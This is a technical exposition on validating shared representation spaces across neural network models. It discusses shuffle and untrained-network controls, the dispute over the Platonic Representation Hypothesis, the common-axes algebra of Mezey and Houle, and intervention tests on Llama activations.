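The last check is to run the analysis separately under two normalisations, such as equal total variance and whitening with a ridge. Patterns that appear under both don't depend much on how we weight the variances. If a pattern appears only with equal total variance, a few models with strong variance along it are probably responsible, and the explained variance per model will show which ones. If it appears only after whitening, it may be a weak pattern that many models share or noise that whitening has amplified. Testing on new inputs is the only way to tell which.

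## Checking that a shared space is real and what it means

Generalized CCA and Procrustes alignment return a shared space for any set of models, even models that have nothing in common. Five checks help to show whether the space is real:

1. Fit the space on some inputs and score it on others.
2. Shuffle the pairing of inputs between models and repeat the analysis, to see what score arises by chance.
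3. Repeat the analysis with untrained networks of the same architectures.
4. Repeat it with a new set of inputs.
5. Test the fitted space on unfamiliar kinds of input.

### Held-out inputs, shuffled pairs and untrained networks

Scoring on held-out inputs catches overfitting, but only if no part of the fit uses those inputs, including the averages, the principal components and any whitening. Gabriel and colleagues at first ran PCA on all their texts, and this alone raised retrieval accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. Near-duplicate texts cause a similar problem if one copy ends up in each half, so it is best to remove them before the split.

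Randomly reordering the rows of every model but one gives a chance level. This leaves each model's covariance matrix, width and outlier units unchanged, and breaks only the link between its inputs and the other models' inputs. If the original analysis searched for the best pair of layers, the shuffled analysis has to repeat that search. With 2,000 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

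Models may share only something trivial even when the p-value is low. Gabriel and colleagues found the strongest agreement at the embedding layer, where a model has only looked up a vector for each token. The distances between texts had an average correlation across models of 0.90 on one set of texts and 0.93 on another. At that layer, texts with words in common are close together in every model, so the agreement is not evidence that the models process text alike.

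Comparing trained models with untrained networks helps separate what the models learned from what comes from their architectures and inputs. Shang and colleagues took the gap between two models on one input, aᵢ − bᵢ, and computed its cosine with the gap on another input, aⱼ − bⱼ. The cosine was 0.87 to 0.96 for trained models, but it was just as high for untrained networks. This measure mostly reflects the difference between the two models' averages, which is the same for every input. Displacement similarity, which cancels the averages, was near zero for untrained networks. Gabriel and colleagues report no comparison with untrained networks, so we don't know how much of the agreement between their models comes from training.

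They repeated the analysis on a second set of texts. For each text, they checked whether two models represented the same other text as the most similar to it. At the last layer, this happened 32 per cent of the time in the first set and 41 per cent in the second, compared with 0.6 per cent by chance. The same people wrote both sets, so their style could still have raised the agreement between models above what it would be on ordinary text.

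### How many dimensions the models share

Shuffling can also determine how many dimensions count as shared. Xu and colleagues did this for the layers of Llama-3.1 70B, counting a dimension as shared if its GCCA eigenvalue was above the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues of the same rank from shuffled data.

Suppose five models, each with ten components, process 10,000 inputs, and the real eigenvalues begin 4.7, 4.2, 2.0 and 1.1. The largest shuffled eigenvalue is also about 1.1, so the test clearly keeps the first three dimensions. The fourth is borderline. It may be just the largest eigenvalue of the leftover noise, but the test compares it with the fourth-largest shuffled eigenvalue, which is smaller, so the test can count one dimension too many. Comparing every real eigenvalue with the largest shuffled one is safer.

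The third eigenvalue shows a more serious limitation. If two models reproduced a pattern exactly and the other three not at all, the eigenvalue would be 2.0. Passing the test therefore shows only that some of the models share a pattern. To find the patterns that all five share, we also need to measure how well each model fits the pattern on held-out inputs. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues, in their study of eleven languages, kept a pattern only if every pair of languages agreed on it.

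Shuffled data are also a very weak baseline for comparing layers of one model, because the layers share a residual stream and neighbouring ones have much in common before any training. An untrained copy of the model would be a more demanding baseline. Xu and colleagues also tried fixed numbers of dimensions from 64 to 2,048, which is a sensible precaution, although the centred activations for 1,854 concepts can vary along at most 1,853 dimensions.

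### What the controls changed in the five-model study

Leaving out source code and non-English text lowered the agreement between Gabriel and colleagues' models on categories of text from 0.914 to 0.808. These two outliers had a large influence on the first figure because 17 of the 45 pairs of categories include at least one of them.

Shuffling the category labels also produced high scores, with an average of 0.627 and a standard deviation of 0.117. The researchers explain that even random groups of texts differ in properties such as word length and word rarity, to which all the models respond. The real score of 0.808 was higher than 95.2 per cent of the shuffled ones. It is therefore almost zero on the calibrated scale described earlier, where zero is the 95th percentile of shuffled scores and one is perfect agreement.

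Individual texts give much stronger evidence than categories, even though their score is lower. At the last layer, the models' distances between texts had an average correlation of 0.64 on the first set and 0.65 on the second. Shuffled values centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. The text score was therefore about 16 standard deviations above chance, compared with only about 1.5 for the category score.

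Tests on unfamiliar kinds of text showed where the shared space stops working. It handled commands and lists well but failed on most mathematical expressions. To find out why, the researchers tested it on ordinary prose full of numbers, where it scored 81 per cent, and on notation with many symbols but fewer numerals, where it scored 24 per cent, so numbers are probably not the main problem. The tests used only ten texts of each kind, too few to draw the boundary more precisely.

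The researchers tested whether the shared space reflects which questions Pythia answers correctly, but the test could not separate correctness from question category. Pythia answered none of the 24 arithmetic questions correctly and 21 of the 24 factual ones, and the space was already known to separate categories. Neighbouring questions would therefore tend to have the same result (right or wrong) even if the space held no information about correctness. Pythia's result on a question matched its result on the nearest question in the space 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent after shuffling.

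If category alone explained the matches, each question's nearest neighbour would be a random question from the same category. All the arithmetic questions would then match, as would about 77 per cent of the factual ones, for an average of 88.6 per cent. The observed result exceeds that by about half a question. Among factual questions alone, the match rate was 83.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent after shuffling (p = 0.25), and a second, harder set gave a similar result. Both sets contained very few wrong answers, so the tests could have missed a weak signal. Shuffling the results within each category, instead of across all the questions, would have exposed the confound from the start.

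They also tried to use the space to choose which model should answer a question. Across four kinds of task, they found no case where this worked better than always using the strongest model.

### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers disagree about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis largely because they apply different checks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) took 1,024 Wikipedia images and found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. They measured agreement between the models as the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. This score rose steadily with the language model's ability to predict text.

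Huh and colleagues propose that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations work for all of them, and that larger models are more likely to find one that does. They acknowledge that a photograph and a caption contain different information, so the two may never lead to identical representations.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied the shuffling check, which greatly weakened the link between ability and agreement for CKA and the Procrustes distance but not for nearest neighbours. One reason is that chance affects these scores differently. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated models of any width share on average 10/1,023 of their neighbours, or about 1 per cent. For CKA, the chance level rises with the number of hidden units. The study also found no agreement on the distances between close neighbours. It therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian"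 hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, changed the inputs instead. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among as many as 15 million items. For one vision model and one language model, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection doesn't fully explain the drop.

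Their explanation is that a small collection often contains no close match, so both models pick something in the same broad category. In a large collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement was stable when the number of neighbours stayed at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement that survived shuffling was not very local. This seems right, although 0.008 is still far above the agreement expected by chance, which is less than one in a million.

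They also tested whether newer language models continue the upward trend. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks they don't, and agreement with vision models seems to level off. On the text-prediction and common-sense benchmarks that Huh and colleagues used, the trend partly continues.

Their most useful result for finding common axes comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They correlated the pairwise distances between images in a vision model with those between descriptions of the same images in a language model. The correlation was 0.75 using only each model's three leading axes and 0.55 using all of them. Models of the same modality agree closely on fine distinctions, so the smaller axes aren't just noise. Vision and language models may therefore share a few broad axes and organize the rest differently.

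You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that agreement isn't only local. They link all the inputs in each model by the shortest network that connects them, called a minimum spanning tree, and count the links that two models share. This score also rises with ability after calibration. However, a minimum spanning tree always connects each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links, and the measure depends more on local structure than the term "global" implies.

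You and colleagues also find that agreement weakens when shared links must have similar lengths. Each link counts by

exp( −|log(length in model 1 / length in model 2)| / τ ),

where smaller values of τ are stricter. If two lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link keeps 91 per cent of its weight at τ = 1 but less than 0.01 per cent at τ = 0.01, which they call a moderate setting. Some of the weakening is therefore automatic. Models could agree fairly well on distances and still score close to zero.

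Shang and colleagues defend the original hypothesis with their displacement measure, using evidence from held-out inputs and untrained networks. But by this measure, vision and language models still agreed much less with each other than models of the same kind did. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' view that the two kinds of model share part of their structure.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for convergence in joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another. Its main theorem states conditions under which two such models learn the same representation up to a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the theorem assumes the best representation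 is unique up to rotation, and that this assumption fails in the simplest case.

Suppose the world has three equally likely states, every view fully identifies the state, and each model represents it by one number. One model uses 1, −1 and 0, and the other uses 1, 1 and −2, both rescaled to variance one. Each model gives every view of a state the same number, so both predict perfectly, yet their numbers are uncorrelated. The theorem could still apply if training also paired views of different states in a suitable way, but Li argues that the experiments don't establish this. Captions also describe only part of an image, which violates another of the theorem's assumptions. Li's objection undermines the proof as an explanation of the experiments but doesn't cast doubt on their results.

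The evidence so far supports shared coarse structure but makes convergence on a single detailed representation look doubtful, at least between vision and language. It is also unclear whether even the shared structure represents reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations, and that strengthening the hypothesis may require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

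### When common axes reflect common causes

Biologists similarly asked whether common axes in two populations mean that the same genes cause their variation. The simulations by Houle and colleagues, described earlier, showed that CPCA can wrongly suggest either answer. Part of the problem was that the software, by default, tests axes from the largest variance to the smallest, so it could miss a common axis further down the list. Testing that axis first helped.

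Mezey and Houle (2003), in *Comparing G Matrices*, worked out when common axes do reflect common causes. In their model, each gene pushes an animal's traits in a fixed direction, and the frequencies of its variants determine how much variance it contributes. Two populations can therefore have the same genes but different variances. With two causes, in directions a and c of length one, the covariance matrices are

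Σ₁ = g₁aa′ + h₁cc′ and Σ₂ = g₂aa′ + h₂cc′,

where g and h are the strengths of the two causes in each population. The matrices have common axes exactly when their products in both orders are equal, and the difference between the products is

Σ₁Σ₂ − Σ₂Σ₁ = (g₁h₂ − g₂h₁)(a′c)(ac′ − ca′).

If the causes have different directions, this is zero only when the causes are at right angles (a′c = 0) or when their strengths are in the same ratio in both populations. Random changes in gene frequencies would soon make the ratios differ. Mezey and Houle conclude that common axes, when they really exist, usually indicate independent groups of genes that both populations share, but that such axes should be rare.

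The same algebra applies if the causes are features in a language model. Suppose two checkpoints share two features, one along unit 1 and the other at 45 degrees to it. Their strengths are 4 and 2 in the first checkpoint and 2 and 4 in the second. The covariance matrices are [5 1; 1 1] and [4 2; 2 2], and their leading axes are at 13.3 and 31.7 degrees. CPCA finds different axes even though the features are identical, and neither leading axis lies along a feature. A change in the mix of inputs could cause this without any change to the model.

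Features at right angles would avoid the problem, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle. But related features needn't have random directions. Shang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.72 between the vectors for a concept and its parent category, such as "dog" and "mammal". Models may also have more features than hidden units, in which case the features can't all be at right angles to each other.

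Two models can also have identical covariance matrices but different features. A model with one feature of variance 8 along unit 1 and another of variance 2 along unit 2 has covariance matrix [8 0; 0 2]. So does a model with two features of variance 5, in the directions (2, 1)/√5 and (2, −1)/√5. No method that uses only covariance matrices can distinguish these models. Crosscoders might be able to, because they also use information about which features are active on the same input.

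Common axes can also be an artefact of small samples. Mezey and Houle report that, with samples of 300 and second axes up to 6 degrees apart, CPCA classified all the axes as common in as many as half of the comparisons. Activation studies, with far more data, usually have the opposite problem.

### Variance and what a model uses

An axis can account for much of a layer's variance and still have little effect on the output. In a linear readout with weights w, an axis v with variance λ contributes λ(w′v)² to the variance of the output if the scores on different axes are uncorrelated. CPCA would rank an axis with variance 8 far above one with variance 0.1, but if their readout weights w′v are 0.01 and 3, the first contributes 0.0008 to the output variance and the second contributes 0.9.

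For this reason, the leading principal components are often poor guides to individual concepts. PCA unsurprisingly does poorly on benchmarks that test whether a direction detects a given concept or steers a model towards it, since it uses no information about which concept is being studied. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* urges similar caution about probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. Finding information in the activations doesn't show what the model does with it.

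An intervention test changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. Xu and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1 70B with 24 example descriptions and their matching words, followed by a new description. They corrupted part of the prompt, ran the model again, and restored only the component of the activations in the shared subspace. This recovered up to 91 per cent of the lost log-probability of the correct answer when they had corrupted the example descriptions, and up to 98 per cent when they had corrupted the new description.

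Removing the subspace from the activations reduced the log-probability by more than 1 in the most sensitive layers but didn't destroy the model's performance, so the model may have other ways to reach the answer. Keeping only the subspace left performance nearly normal in most layers.

All these effects were much larger than for random subspaces of the same size, but that is a weak comparison. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours high-variance directions, whereas a random subspace contains only an average share of the variance. Replacing most of the variance comes close to replacing the whole activation, which would restore the answer whether or not the layers shared those directions. A fairer control would use directions that the layers don't share but that have equal variance. Zheng and colleagues used a control closer to this, changing the activations by the same amount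 along other directions.

Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments could be adapted to compare models. They measured the difference between two concepts in the subspace from one prompt, rotated it into the subspace from a prompt with other examples, and added it to the second prompt's activations. This shifted the model's answer from one concept towards the other almost as well as a difference measured in the second prompt's own subspace. They had fitted the rotation on separate concepts, so memorizing the test items can't explain the effect.

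To test whether two models use a common axis in similar ways, one could take the difference from "cat" to "dog" along that axis in the first model, map it through the shared space, and add it to the second model's activations for "cat". If the second model's answers then move towards "dog", and a difference mapped through a space fitted on shuffled pairs doesn't have this effect, the models probably use the axis similarly. If the answers don't change, the axis may still be a real pattern in both models, but the second model doesn't seem to use it to tell "cat" from "dog".
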